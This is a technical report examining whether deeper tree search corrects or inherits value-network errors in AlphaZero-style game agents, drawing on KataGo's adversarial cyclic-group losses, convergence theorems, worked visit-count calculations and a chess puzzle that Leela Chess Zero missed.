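# Does deeper search repair or inherit value-network errors in game agents that know the rules exactly?

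## How AlphaZero-style agents choose moves and where their errors can arise

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. It reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours of training. Later Go programs such as ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo use the same design, in which a neural network evaluates positions and a tree search uses the exact rules to look ahead before each move.

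These programs are far stronger than any human, but they sometimes make blunders that an amateur would avoid. For example, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, loses games to opponents who let it build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Whether a longer search would prevent such blunders depends on how the search uses the network, so this section follows the choice of a single move from start to finish.

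### The rules and the network

AlphaZero starts with little knowledge of a game beyond its rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), its search uses perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position after a sequence of moves, detect that a game has ended, and score it. The program also uses the rules to set the probability of every illegal move to zero. It has no opening book or table of solved endgames.

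The network supplies everything else. Its input is a stack of grids that mark where each side's stones or pieces are now and where they were over the last few moves. It has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a prior, a probability that steers the search. The value head estimates from the position alone how likely the player to move is to win, and gives this as a single number, usually between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). Early versions of AlphaGo, the family of Go programs from which AlphaZero descends, used two separate networks for these jobs (DeepMind, 2017). People still speak of a policy network and a value network, although the two now share most of their layers.

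Both heads produce their output in one pass, and the search does the looking ahead. The pass uses the same amount of calculation for every position, whether forty moves of fighting will decide the game or only one point is left to play for.

### One visit of the search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a legal move, leading to a node for the resulting position. The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, a name that dates from programs that judged a position by playing quick, partly random games to the end. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped those games from AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, and relied on the value head instead.

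The tree grows by one position per visit, a single pass from the root to a new position. (Papers also write "simulation" or "playout".) A visit begins with selection. At each position on the way down, the program picks the move a that maximises

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where

- Q(a) is the average of the evaluations that earlier visits brought back from positions below a, from the point of view of the player to move;
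- P(a) is the prior that the policy head gave to a;
- n(a) is the number of earlier visits that went through a;
- N is the number of earlier visits that went through any move at this position, so the sum of all the n(a);
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 for KataGo.

Q(a) is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to move a shrinks its bonus by enlarging the denominator. When the visits go to other moves, √N grows and the bonus for a slowly rises again.

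In an invented example, a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.70. Move B has a prior of 0.30, 20 visits and an average of 0.55. Move C has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. A's total is 0.70 + 1.1 × 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.78, and B's is about 0.71. C has no average yet, so Wu uses the average of the whole position minus 0.2 times the square root of the combined prior of the moves already visited, which is about 0.67 − 0.19 = 0.48. The bonus adds 0.11, bringing C's total to 0.59. A has the highest total, so it gets the next visit. If the averages of A and B stay the same, C gets its first visit only after the position has had about 460 visits.

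On the opponent's turns, the program uses the same rule and follows the move that looks best for the opponent. One network supplies the priors and values for both players, and the program has no separate model of the opponent.

Selection stops when the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, the program adds that position to the tree. In the evaluation step, it runs the network once on the position. The policy head gives priors for the available moves, and the value head estimates who is winning. If the game is over at that position, the program instead uses the actual result under the rules, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains in its description of KataGo's search.

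The visit ends with backup, in which the program averages the new evaluation with the earlier ones at every preceding position on the searched line. If a move has 99 visits and an average of 0.70, and the hundredth visit returns −0.80, a near-certain loss, the average falls to 0.685. Classical chess engines instead assume that both sides play the best moves according to the engine's evaluations, and they back up only the value of the resulting line.

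After a set number of visits, the program normally plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a move with three visits can have a high average by luck, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high or its prior was high. In his test matches, Wu instead had KataGo choose by a cautious lower estimate of each move's value, and during training the choice is partly random.

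Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues entered its network in a tournament without search, playing the move with the highest prior each turn. It reached 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so with a 2,130-point deficit the network alone has almost no chance of winning.

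### Training by self-play

The network gets its skill from games that the program plays against itself, with a search before every move. For each position the program stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game for the player to move, written z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following quantity small:

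(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

Here v is the value head's estimate and p is the policy head's move probabilities. The squared difference pulls v towards the result of the game. The term with the logarithm is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the policy head to imitate the search. The last term, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing large, a common precaution against overfitting.

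Training the policy head to imitate the search helps because the search usually finds better moves than the policy head does alone. The trained policy head then gives the next search a better start, which produces better games for the value head to learn from. DeepMind describes the gain in each round as small. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, with 1,600 visits for each move.

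Such a loop could settle into a narrow repertoire. To vary the games, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, and chose each of the first 30 moves at random with probability proportional to its visit count. Both sides are still copies of one agent, however. Positions that neither copy would steer towards are off-distribution, meaning rare or absent in the training games, and the procedure does not guarantee that the networks will judge them well. The label z also records who won the game as the agent played it, which may differ from who would win with perfect play, so a mistake that both sides share can pass into the training data.

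### Go, and KataGo

Most of the evidence on search and network errors comes from Go, so this report uses a few of the game's terms. Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board.

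An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. The opponent cannot usefully play into a one-point eye while the group has liberties elsewhere, because the new stone would have none. A group with two separate eyes therefore never loses its last liberty, and players call it alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, even if its stones stay on the board.

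In a ko, each side could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid the immediate recapture. Most rule sets also ban any move that recreates an earlier position, a rule called superko (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). The game ends when both players pass. The winner is whoever occupies or surrounds more points, after White receives compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points.

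In Go, the stones in a chain share their liberties, the empty points next to the chain. Whether a stone in one corner is captured can therefore depend on an empty point at the far end of its chain, and a network that builds its evaluation from small neighbourhoods has to carry that information across the board.

KataGo is an AlphaZero-style Go program that Wu designed to learn with little computation. AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 years of processor time on Google's own chips. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards, using about a fiftieth of the computation ELF needed. The chess paper *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for this kind of training. Players adopted it for its value as a teacher. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* recalls that it estimated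 the score in points, which made it a better teacher than programs that gave only a chance of winning.

Part of the saving came from how KataGo allocates its visits in training. Each game gives the value head only one result to learn from, so the value head benefits from many quick games. The policy head needs long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the priors and so gives it little to learn from. Wu used a full search of 600 visits, later 1,000, on a quarter of the turns and a fast search of 100, later 200, on the rest, and recorded only the full searches as training data.

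KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board. If one misjudged corner decides a game, the win or loss alone doesn't identify that corner, but the ownership target shows where the error occurred. When Wu removed these targets from a shorter training run, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, the largest loss from any single omission he tried. KataGo also uses the score prediction during play. Its search maximises winning plus a smaller reward for a good score, so its Q(a) averages this combined quantity rather than the chance of winning alone.

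AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones, their recent history and the colour to play. KataGo's network also receives which moves the ko rules forbid, which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chain of capture threats with no escape), and which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties. It has to work out larger liberty counts from the board. Wu also added layers that pool information from the whole board, since layers that process only neighbouring points spread information across it slowly.

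KataGo has used a long series of networks. Volunteers have run the training since November 2020, and KataGo's training site lists more than 106 million training games. In March 2022 the developers replaced the search tree with a graph, so that different move orders leading to the same position share evaluations. In August 2026 they began switching self-play to transformer networks, which differ from the convolutional networks Wu described in 2019. Results from 2022 or 2023 therefore concern older networks, but those networks were already strong. Wang and colleagues rated the strongest network of 2022, without search, as comparable to a top-100 European player, and Tseng and colleagues estimated that a network from late 2023 reached superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

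### Why a blunder points to the network

A planner can go wrong because its model of the world is wrong. If a robot arm reaches for a cup and the cup slides further than the model predicted, the rest of the plan no longer applies. Some game programs run the same risk, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learns its own model of the game and uses it to search.

AlphaZero and KataGo search with an exact simulator of the game. When they follow a line for ten moves, they reach the same position those moves would produce on a real board, captures included, so none of their blunders come from a wrong model of the game. They may still fail to foresee the opponent's reply, but every legal reply is available to the search. If the search neglects the right one, the cause lies in its priors and evaluations.

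The inference depends on the software implementing the rules correctly and on the match using the rules the program is set up for. KataGo's developers mention "some rules fixes for data generation" in a note of August 2026, so implementation errors do occur. A mismatch between rule sets is easier to exclude, because Wang and colleagues configured KataGo for a form of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set for computer Go, that was at least as common in its training as any other.

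Because the agent knows the rules exactly, its errors can come only from the numbers the network supplies or from how the search uses them. The prior for the decisive move can be so low that the search never visits it. The value head can give a lost position a winning value. Averaging can also hide an important evaluation, whether favorable or unfavorable. In the example above, a single evaluation of −0.80 changed a total based on 99 others by only 0.015, so the program would still have preferred the move even if that one evaluation was right and the other 99 were wrong.

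Blunders come from limited search as well as from network errors. An agent with a perfect policy head could simply play the move with the highest prior, and one with a perfect value head could try each legal move once and choose the one that leaves the opponent worst off. Unlimited search would also remove the need for the networks. Because √N grows without bound, the search would visit every move with a prior above zero repeatedly, and every line would eventually reach the end of the game, where the rules supply the true result. Given enough visits, those results would outweigh the value head's estimates.

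Real agents are far from both extremes. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible positions in Go, while a search of 10^7 visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Almost all the evaluations in such a search are the value head's estimates for unfinished games. Each blunder is thus a network error that a finite search failed to correct, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of the two.

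An experimenter can freeze the networks, raise the number of visits per move, and see whether the agent finds the right move. The visit count is a slightly rough measure of search, because very large searches run on many processor threads at once and, as Wang and colleagues note, more threads tend to weaken play at the same number of visits. Even so, few other fields allow such a clean test of learned judgement. To correct a wrong evaluation, the search has to find a refutation, the sequence of moves that proves the evaluation wrong, and opinions differ on whether it will.

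If deeper search repairs an error, more visits lead the agent to the right move with the same networks, because the search follows the refutation of the wrong move far enough to reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly or that the rules can score. The agent still chooses the wrong move after more visits if the search inherits the error from the evaluations and priors it relies on.

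## The case that deeper search repairs value errors

The argument for repair starts from the results of finished games, the only evaluations in the search tree that cannot be wrong. In the search that Wang and colleagues describe, the value head's estimate of an unfinished position enters the averages only once, but every visit to a finished position adds its exact result again. With enough visits, the exact results can therefore outweigh any single wrong estimate.

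One attack on KataGo shows how little search it can take to repair a value error. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that lures KataGo into passing while KataGo is behind under the scoring rules. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. This beat KataGo almost every time when it played without search, but stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The loss was only two passes away, so even a small search could reach it.

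### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Most errors lie much further from the end of the game, where the case for deeper search rests on a theorem. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) treats every position in the tree as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler divides plays between slot machines with unknown payouts, and must weigh the machine that has paid best so far against others that may turn out better. The paper's algorithm, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move with the highest average plus a bonus, as AlphaZero does, but uses no priors. The bonus is proportional to √(ln t / s), where t is the number of visits to the position and s is the number that went through the move.

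The theorem covers games of limited length with a fixed number of moves per position and bounded rewards. As the number of visits n grows, the probability that UCT ranks a wrong move first at the root falls to zero, and the expected error of the root's average shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. One move before the end, every move leads to a known result. The search gives a shrinking share of its visits to the worse moves, so the average for that position approaches the result of the best move. In the position before it, the average for each move therefore settles on the correct value, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier position up to the root. The bonus ensures that the search eventually retries a good move whose early results were poor.

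The original proof had a gap. It assumed that the averages stray far from their limits only with exponentially small probability, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, considered unlikely to hold, because the results at each position depend on the choices the search has already made below it. They replaced the logarithmic bonus with one that grows as t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) and proved convergence for that version. AlphaGo Zero's bonus grows as t^(1/2)/s, which they call qualitatively similar, although their theorem does not cover it. Their bound is

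|E[Vₙ(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γ^H · ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

where

- Vₙ(s) is the search's estimate for position s after n visits, and V*(s) is the value under best play;
- H is the depth at which the search stops and asks for an evaluation;
- ε₀ is the largest error that the evaluation makes at any position;
- γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first term is the error carried up from the evaluations, and the second is the error from making only n visits. The theorem also requires a finite set of moves with deterministic outcomes, which Go has. But Go has no discount, since a win counts the same whenever it comes. With γ = 1, the first term would stay at ε₀ however deep the search went, until its lines reached the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and the evaluation error is zero. So this kind of bound guarantees a correct answer when the search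 is complete, but it doesn't guarantee steady improvement before then.

With enough simulations, the moves that a tree search chooses converge to optimal play, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) stated when they introduced AlphaGo. For AlphaZero-style agents, this convergence also requires every legal move to have a prior above zero. The policy head's output formula ensures this, so in principle the search can find any refutation. In tic-tac-toe, the search can follow every line to its end, so an agent can play optimally even with a faulty value head.

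### How long convergence can take

The theorem does not establish how many visits a real game needs. An error that shrinks as n^(−1/2) needs a hundred times as many visits to fall to a tenth of its size, and the O in the bound omits a constant that may be enormous. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the rate dispiriting and adds that in the worst case the time and memory UCT needs depend on the number of possible positions, a dependence that tree search was meant to avoid.

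Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, worked out a bad case for AlphaZero's own selection rule. Their game has one player and D steps. At each step the player either stops and collects a reward or continues. Stopping at the first step pays 1 − 1/D, and every later stop pays 1/D less than the one before. Only a player who continues through all D steps receives the full reward of 1. With equal priors for the two choices, the search needs at least

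2^(2^k) visits, where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down,

before it completes the best line for the first time. Here c is the exploration constant multiplied by the prior. For D = 20 and c = 2, k is 8 and the bound is 2^256, or about 10^77 visits. Trying every possible sequence of 20 two-way choices would take about a million.

Every reward in this game is an exact result, so no evaluation is wrong. The search fails because the right path looks worse at each step until the last. A refutation that begins with several apparent sacrifices has the same structure. Orseau and Munos point out that their bound would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished position, but the search that Wang and colleagues describe does.

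A supporter of repair can answer that the chain was designed to mislead the search and that ordinary game trees mislead it less. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player trees in which, as in Go, a count at the end decides the winner. The number of visits UCT needed to find the correct move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the length of the game. Alpha-beta, the standard algorithm of classical chess engines, needs about as many. B^(D/2) is the square root of the number of possible lines of play. With eight moves per position and a game length of eight, it is 4,096, compared with 16.8 million possible lines.

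The work still grows exponentially with depth, which is why the policy head matters so much to the case for deeper search. Kocsis and Szepesvári calculate that if a search can ignore half the moves at every step, its work falls by a factor of 2^D, where D is the depth, or about a thousandfold for a line of ten moves. Good priors have much the same effect, so a search of practical size may find a refutation made of moves that the policy head favours long before the theorem's limit.

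### Search as policy improvement

A search can also correct an error without reaching the end of the game. In reinforcement learning, policy improvement means starting from a way of choosing moves, evaluating where those moves lead, and shifting towards the ones that do better. Silver and Barreto's *Simulation-based Search* describes AlphaZero's search and its relatives as alternating between policy improvement and policy evaluation, which estimates how well the current way of choosing moves performs.

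*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the idea a mathematical form. If y(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, AlphaZero's selection rule approximately maximises

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ_N · KL(P, y)

where q(a) is the value of each move, and KL(P, y) measures how far the visit shares depart from the priors P. Each visit goes to the move for which one more visit would raise this quantity fastest. The weight λ_N falls as the number of visits N grows, so a short search stays close to the priors and a long one follows the values. An unjustified preference in the policy head therefore fades with more search.

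With deeper search, the values still come from the value head, but it evaluates later positions, which are often easier. Stones in Go never move, so the board fills up and one group after another becomes clearly alive or dead. Capture also helps, because once a large group has been removed, the shape that the value head evaluated wrongly is gone and one side is far behind. Wang and colleagues measured how well KataGo, with 4,096 visits per move, predicted the results of games it lost through cyclic groups. Its predictions were much worse than in self-play for most of the game, but came close to the self-play level about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

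This partly makes up for what the theorem loses without a discount. The bound must allow for the largest error at any position, but repair in practice requires only smaller errors at the positions the search reaches. Whether they are smaller is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by type of position.

Looking ahead helps a great deal, at least in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that searching with 8 visits per move made the strongest KataGo network of 2022 about 325 Elo stronger than it was without search, and that 512 visits made it about 1,762 Elo stronger. In their plots, strength rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the visit count, at similar rates for networks of very different quality, so each doubling of visits added a similar amount of Elo. A large part of that gain must come from correcting the networks' first choices. These figures are averages over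 ordinary play, though, so a network could have a rare blind spot that doesn't affect them.

Even in theory, search does not always improve the policy. According to *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, AlphaZero can fail to improve on its policy head when the search does not visit every move at the root. In the earlier example, a search of fewer than about 460 visits would not have visited move C.

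More search can even make decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, constructed artificial games in which every position is either won or lost, and proved that UCT can choose worse moves with more visits even when it evaluates every position perfectly. This happens because UCT averages results. If it spreads its visits too evenly, it mixes wins and losses from deep in the tree, where good and bad branches contain nearly the same proportion of each. The proof requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 log N)), which is about 8,500 for 1,000 visits and far higher than any practical program uses, although their experiments suggest that the effect occurs more widely in this family of games.

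They also cite earlier work on classical search, which found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. The effect was not widespread in real games. Go has many moves per position, but KataGo's value head gives finely graded estimates, so the result is weak evidence that the effect would occur in KataGo.

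Training on search results can also improve the networks themselves. Shah and colleagues proved that a program that repeatedly searches from sampled positions and learns from the results can bring its value estimates as close to the true values as desired. Their program learns by averaging over nearby positions instead of training a neural network. The proof assumes that similar positions have similar values and that the program samples evenly from all possible positions. The first assumption fails in Go whenever a single stone decides whether a large group lives. The second fails in self-play, because the program samples the positions its own moves lead to.

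### How a refutation overturns an average

Even if the search finds the refutation, the wrong move still has a good average from earlier visits, and the new results have to outweigh it.

In an invented example with values from −1 to 1, a wrong move has an average of 0.8 after 1,000 visits, and the best alternative has an average of 0.2. The search then finds the refutation, and every later visit to the wrong move returns −1. This is a fair simplification, because most later visits follow the refutation once it has worked for the opponent.

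After n further visits, the wrong move's total is 800 − n, spread over 1,000 + n visits. The two averages are equal when

(800 − n)/(1,000 + n) = 0.2

which gives n = 500. The exploration bonus favours the less visited alternative, so some visits will switch to it a little earlier. The agent still isn't ready to change its move, however. It normally plays the most visited move, and the wrong one now has 1,500 visits. The alternative has to pass 1,500 as well, which brings the whole search to just over 3,000. With a budget of 2,000 visits, the agent would play the wrong move even though it had found the refutation about halfway through.

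More generally, a wrong move with M visits and an average of q needs M(q − r)/(1 + r) further visits before it falls to the level of an alternative at r. This delay is proportional to M. With the averages in this example, a refutation found after a million visits needs another half a million to bring the averages level, and the agent changes its move only if the refutation appears within roughly the first third of the search. If the alternative looked worse, at −0.5, the averages would level after 2,600 further visits instead of 500, and the agent would need about 7,200 visits in total to change its move.

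The search takes longer than in the example if the key move of the refutation comes several moves down the line. The positions above that move then have favourable averages of their own, and visits keep going to harmless replies until those averages fall. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that because UCT averages, the value and visit count a position has already built up affect how long convergence takes, even after the search has identified a winning strategy. Choosing the final move by the cautious lower estimate that Wu used in his test matches can shorten the last stage. KataGo still has to wait for the averages to cross, but it can then switch before the alternative has the most visits.

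### How far the supporters go

Few people who have studied KataGo's blunders claim without reservation that deeper search repairs value errors. Wang and colleagues agree that it does in the limit, writing that "asymptotically, search leads to robustness". They also call search a practical tool, partly because their attack won fewer games when KataGo had more visits, and partly because longer searches with the same network found the right move in many lost games. But they say search is not enough, because the amount needed to guarantee correct play is computationally impossible and KataGo remained vulnerable at the amounts they could test.

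Adam Gleave, who managed that project, had doubted that an attack would be easy to find, partly because an adversary has to beat the tree search as well as the network. He notes that the search has a worst-case guarantee, but only in the limit of infinite search.

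## The case that deeper search inherits value errors

At the budgets people use, KataGo's search mostly checks the network's evaluation of a position against the same network's evaluations of later positions. An error can survive this for three reasons. The value head may make the same mistake at every position the search reaches (shared error). The policy head may rate the refutation so low that the search hardly ever tries it (low priors). And when the search does find the refutation, it averages the result with thousands of earlier wrong evaluations (dilution).

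### Shared error

Averaging reduces random errors but not an error shared by all the positions being averaged. Suppose the value head's error at each position below a certain move is the sum of a fixed part b and a random part of typical size s. The average of n evaluations then has an error of b plus a random part of about s/√n. With s = 0.3, the random part shrinks to 0.03 after 100 visits and to 0.003 after 10,000, while b does not change. If the value head gives about +0.6 to positions in which the agent is certain to lose, where the true value is −1, then b is 1.6, and the average gets closer to +0.6 as the number of visits grows.

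The errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. If σ is the typical error at one position and the errors at any two positions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.25, ten visits reduce the typical error from 0.40 to about 0.23, but a million visits reduce it only to 0.20.

Positions in one search tree are similar, so their value errors are likely to be correlated, especially in Go. If the value head mistakes a doomed group for a living one, it repeats the mistake in each new evaluation, because the group keeps nearly the same shape until a player captures it. Later positions are often easier to judge, as supporters of repair argue, but that helps only if the search gets past the capture. A shared error would explain why KataGo's predictions stayed poor for so long in the games it lost through cyclic groups.

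A shared error doesn't always lead to a wrong move, though. The chess endgame of king and rook against king is small enough for a database to hold the exact number of moves to mate for every position. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, added random errors to such a database and let a classical search look up to 32 half-moves ahead. The resulting values were too optimistic for White, because on White's turns the search picks whichever noisy value looks best, and that value tends to err in White's favour. Most of this bias appeared in the first two half-moves of search. But the bias shifted all of White's options by about the same amount, so it hardly changed their order, and White's play improved with depth before levelling off. This held as long as the typical size of the added errors was below three moves. With larger errors, White could not force mate within the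 50 moves allowed.

The error, then, causes a blunder only if it affects some moves more than others. Suppose a large group in a Go position needs one more defensive move, but the value head evaluates the group as already safe. If the agent defends, the group is safe and the evaluation is correct, say +0.5. If the agent takes points elsewhere, the value head gives +0.7, because it still counts the group as safe and adds the extra points, although the true value is −1. Only positions after the second move carry the error, and they all carry it until the group is captured. A longer search that stops before the capture will compare the same two values more precisely and choose the wrong move again.

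### Low priors

The search has to play out the attack to reach the positions after the capture, but the policy head may prevent this by giving the attacking moves low probability. The policy and value heads share most of their layers, so a shape that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other. A network that rates a group as safe is unlikely to recommend attacking it. The same network also chooses the opponent's moves inside the tree, so the simulated opponent misses the attack too.

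AlphaZero's selection rule shows how long this can delay a discovery. The bonus of an untried move is c · P · √N, and the move receives its first visit when this makes up for the value gap g, the difference between the average of the best-looking move and the value that the program assigns to the untried one. This happens at about

N = (g / cP)²

In an invented example, the agent is considering a wrong move. From the opponent's point of view, the ordinary replies average 0.2, while the refutation starts with an apparent sacrifice that looks like −0.9, a gap of 1.1. With c = 1.5 and a prior of 0.01, the search first tries the sacrifice after (1.1/0.015)², or about 5,400 visits. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 540,000 visits.

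Many refutations need more than one surprising move. Suppose the opponent must find a second move with the same prior and the same gap further down the same line. The search won't try that move until the position before it has had about 5,400 visits of its own, and all of those have to come through the first sacrifice, which still looks terrible. Once a move has n visits, its bonus is divided by 1 + n, so its next visit comes only when N reaches about

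(g(1 + n) / cP)²

With n = 5,400, this is about 1.6 × 10¹¹. The total depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior of each surprising move | Visits before the search tries the first | Visits before it tries the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 540,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

If 10⁷ visits take an hour, 1.6 × 10¹¹ take almost two years. A third surprising move with a prior of 0.01 would raise the total to about 10²⁶ visits, because each additional move more than squares the total. The bound that Orseau and Munos proved for their chain of misleading rewards grows similarly.

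These figures assume, among other things, that the values stay constant. In practice, the sacrifice's value may rise once the search has explored the positions after it, which closes the gap and makes the second discovery happen sooner. The figures also assume that the agent's replies between the two surprising moves are forced, so that every visit to the first move also reaches the position before the second. If only a third of the visits continue down the right line, the first move needs three times as many visits and the total is nine times as large.

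The constant c may also change. In AlphaZero's published formula, which *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) reproduces, c grows with the logarithm of the visit count. If c had grown tenfold by the time the search turned to the second move, the total would drop from 1.6 × 10¹¹ to about 1.6 × 10⁹.

Programs also differ in the value they give to an untried move. The calculation above uses a pessimistic one, equal to the value the network would give the move if it evaluated it. KataGo's rule assigns a higher value, which leaves a gap of only about 0.2 before the first visit. With Wu's c of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 330 visits, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 33,000. But after that first visit, the search uses the network's value for the move, −0.9, and the full gap of 1.1 applies. The first sacrifice then needs about 330 visits before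 the search tries the second one, and the total still comes to about 1.1 billion. KataGo has failed to solve some cyclic-group positions even with about a billion visits, though we can't tell from the calculation alone whether low priors are the reason.

The top row of the table shows why such delays seldom matter in ordinary play. If the policy head gives each key move a prior of 0.1, a search of 160,000 visits is enough to try both, which a strong computer can manage. Low priors keep search from correcting an error only where the policy head badly underrates the refutation, usually at more than one move.

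### Dilution

In the two-sacrifice example, the second surprising move wins for the opponent, so every visit to it returns +1 from the opponent's side. The first sacrifice already has 5,400 visits with an average of −0.9, and it needs about 7,400 successful visits before its average reaches 0.2, the level of the ordinary replies. These visits come quickly because each success raises the move's score, and the selection rule picks it again immediately.

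The delay is much longer nearer the root, because the averages there include all the earlier visits. By now the agent's wrong move has 1.6 × 10¹¹ visits with an average of −0.2 from the agent's side. If the best alternative has a value of −0.4, the wrong move needs another 53 billion bad results before its average falls that low. In this example, dilution adds about a third to a search that was already too long to be practical.

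In a search without a neural network, averaging can hide a refutation much more thoroughly. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, tested UCT on chess positions that contained traps, which they define as moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. A trap's level indicates how deep the win lies. A classical search would detect a level-5 trap by looking six half-moves ahead. Shallow traps are common, appearing in about 12% of the positions sampled from grandmaster games 47 half-moves in.

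A move into a trap should have a value near −1. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT valued the trap move at −0.066 and its top-ranked move at −0.056. In another, with a level-7 trap, the values were 0.004 and 0.011. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search from the lost position, so that every visit had to pass through it. With a level-3 trap, the average value soon fell to −1. With traps at levels 5 and 7, it generally stayed above −0.15, even after UCT had visited ten times as many positions as the classical search needed to prove the loss. Some runs did find the level-7 win, but in that case nearly 95% of UCT's visits were to positions deeper than the winning line required.

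AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with a search that also averages, so good priors and evaluations must overcome most of this problem. Ramanujan and colleagues also thought such abrupt losses "highly unlikely or even impossible" in Go, where the winner depends on territory all over the board. But losing a large ring of stones comes close, because it can turn a comfortable win into a hopeless loss in a single move.

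### A forced mate that Leela missed

A chess puzzle from 1970 shows how evaluations, priors and averaging work in a real AlphaZero-style program. Gijs van Breukelen composed it, and when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a 1987 tournament in Brussels, only former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White appears to be losing but can force mate. The original had a flaw, so Maharaj and colleagues used a corrected version in which the mate takes 15 moves. They gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero's chess.

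In a 2021 test on one position, the version of Leela available then had not found the mate after analysing 60 million positions, and it still gave White a winning chance of about 6%. The solution starts with a knight check, which had a prior of 7.4% from the policy head and received 7.4% of the visits. A knight capture had a prior of 15.8% and received 92.5% of the visits. The capture's prior was only about twice the check's, but it received more than twelve times as many visits, so the evaluations must account for much of the imbalance. It remains unexplained why the capture is missing from the table of Leela's five best-rated moves, although it had received nearly all the visits.

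The prior for the first move was not especially low. The harder step comes two moves later, when White has to give a bishop check that lets the black king take the knight. In the line Leela ranked best after the correct first move, White also plays the correct second move but then promotes a pawn instead of giving the check. Maharaj and colleagues explain that White is already behind in material at that point, and the sacrifice works only if the search finds the entire mate.

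Once the first move had been played for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. In the original search, that move had received 7.4% of the 60 million visits, or about 4.4 million, so Leela may not have been far from the solution. At the same share, the move would have reached 5.5 million visits after about 74 million in total, plus any more needed to overturn the averages. The case is therefore better evidence that search can be slow to repair a value error than that it never does.

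Stockfish, the leading classical chess engine, did solve the puzzle, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. It evaluates positions much faster than Leela, but Maharaj and colleagues calculate that Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as a fair match would have allowed. Stockfish was slow too, because the bishop sacrifice looks unpromising and Stockfish searches such moves less deeply. Once it had the first move, it searched about 500 million positions to find the mate, roughly ninety times as many as Leela.

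### When more search makes the decision worse

An agent that inherits an error plays the same wrong move with 100,000 visits as it does with 100. In principle, the extra visits can also make an agent switch from the right move to a wrong one. Researchers discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, while trying to explain why deeper search helps.

Around 1980, Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax, the method by which classical chess engines back up only the value of the best line. He hoped to show that values from deeper in the tree are more reliable than a direct evaluation of the current position. Sadikov and colleagues recount that the deeper values were slightly less reliable in the model, and that Beal called the result disappointing.

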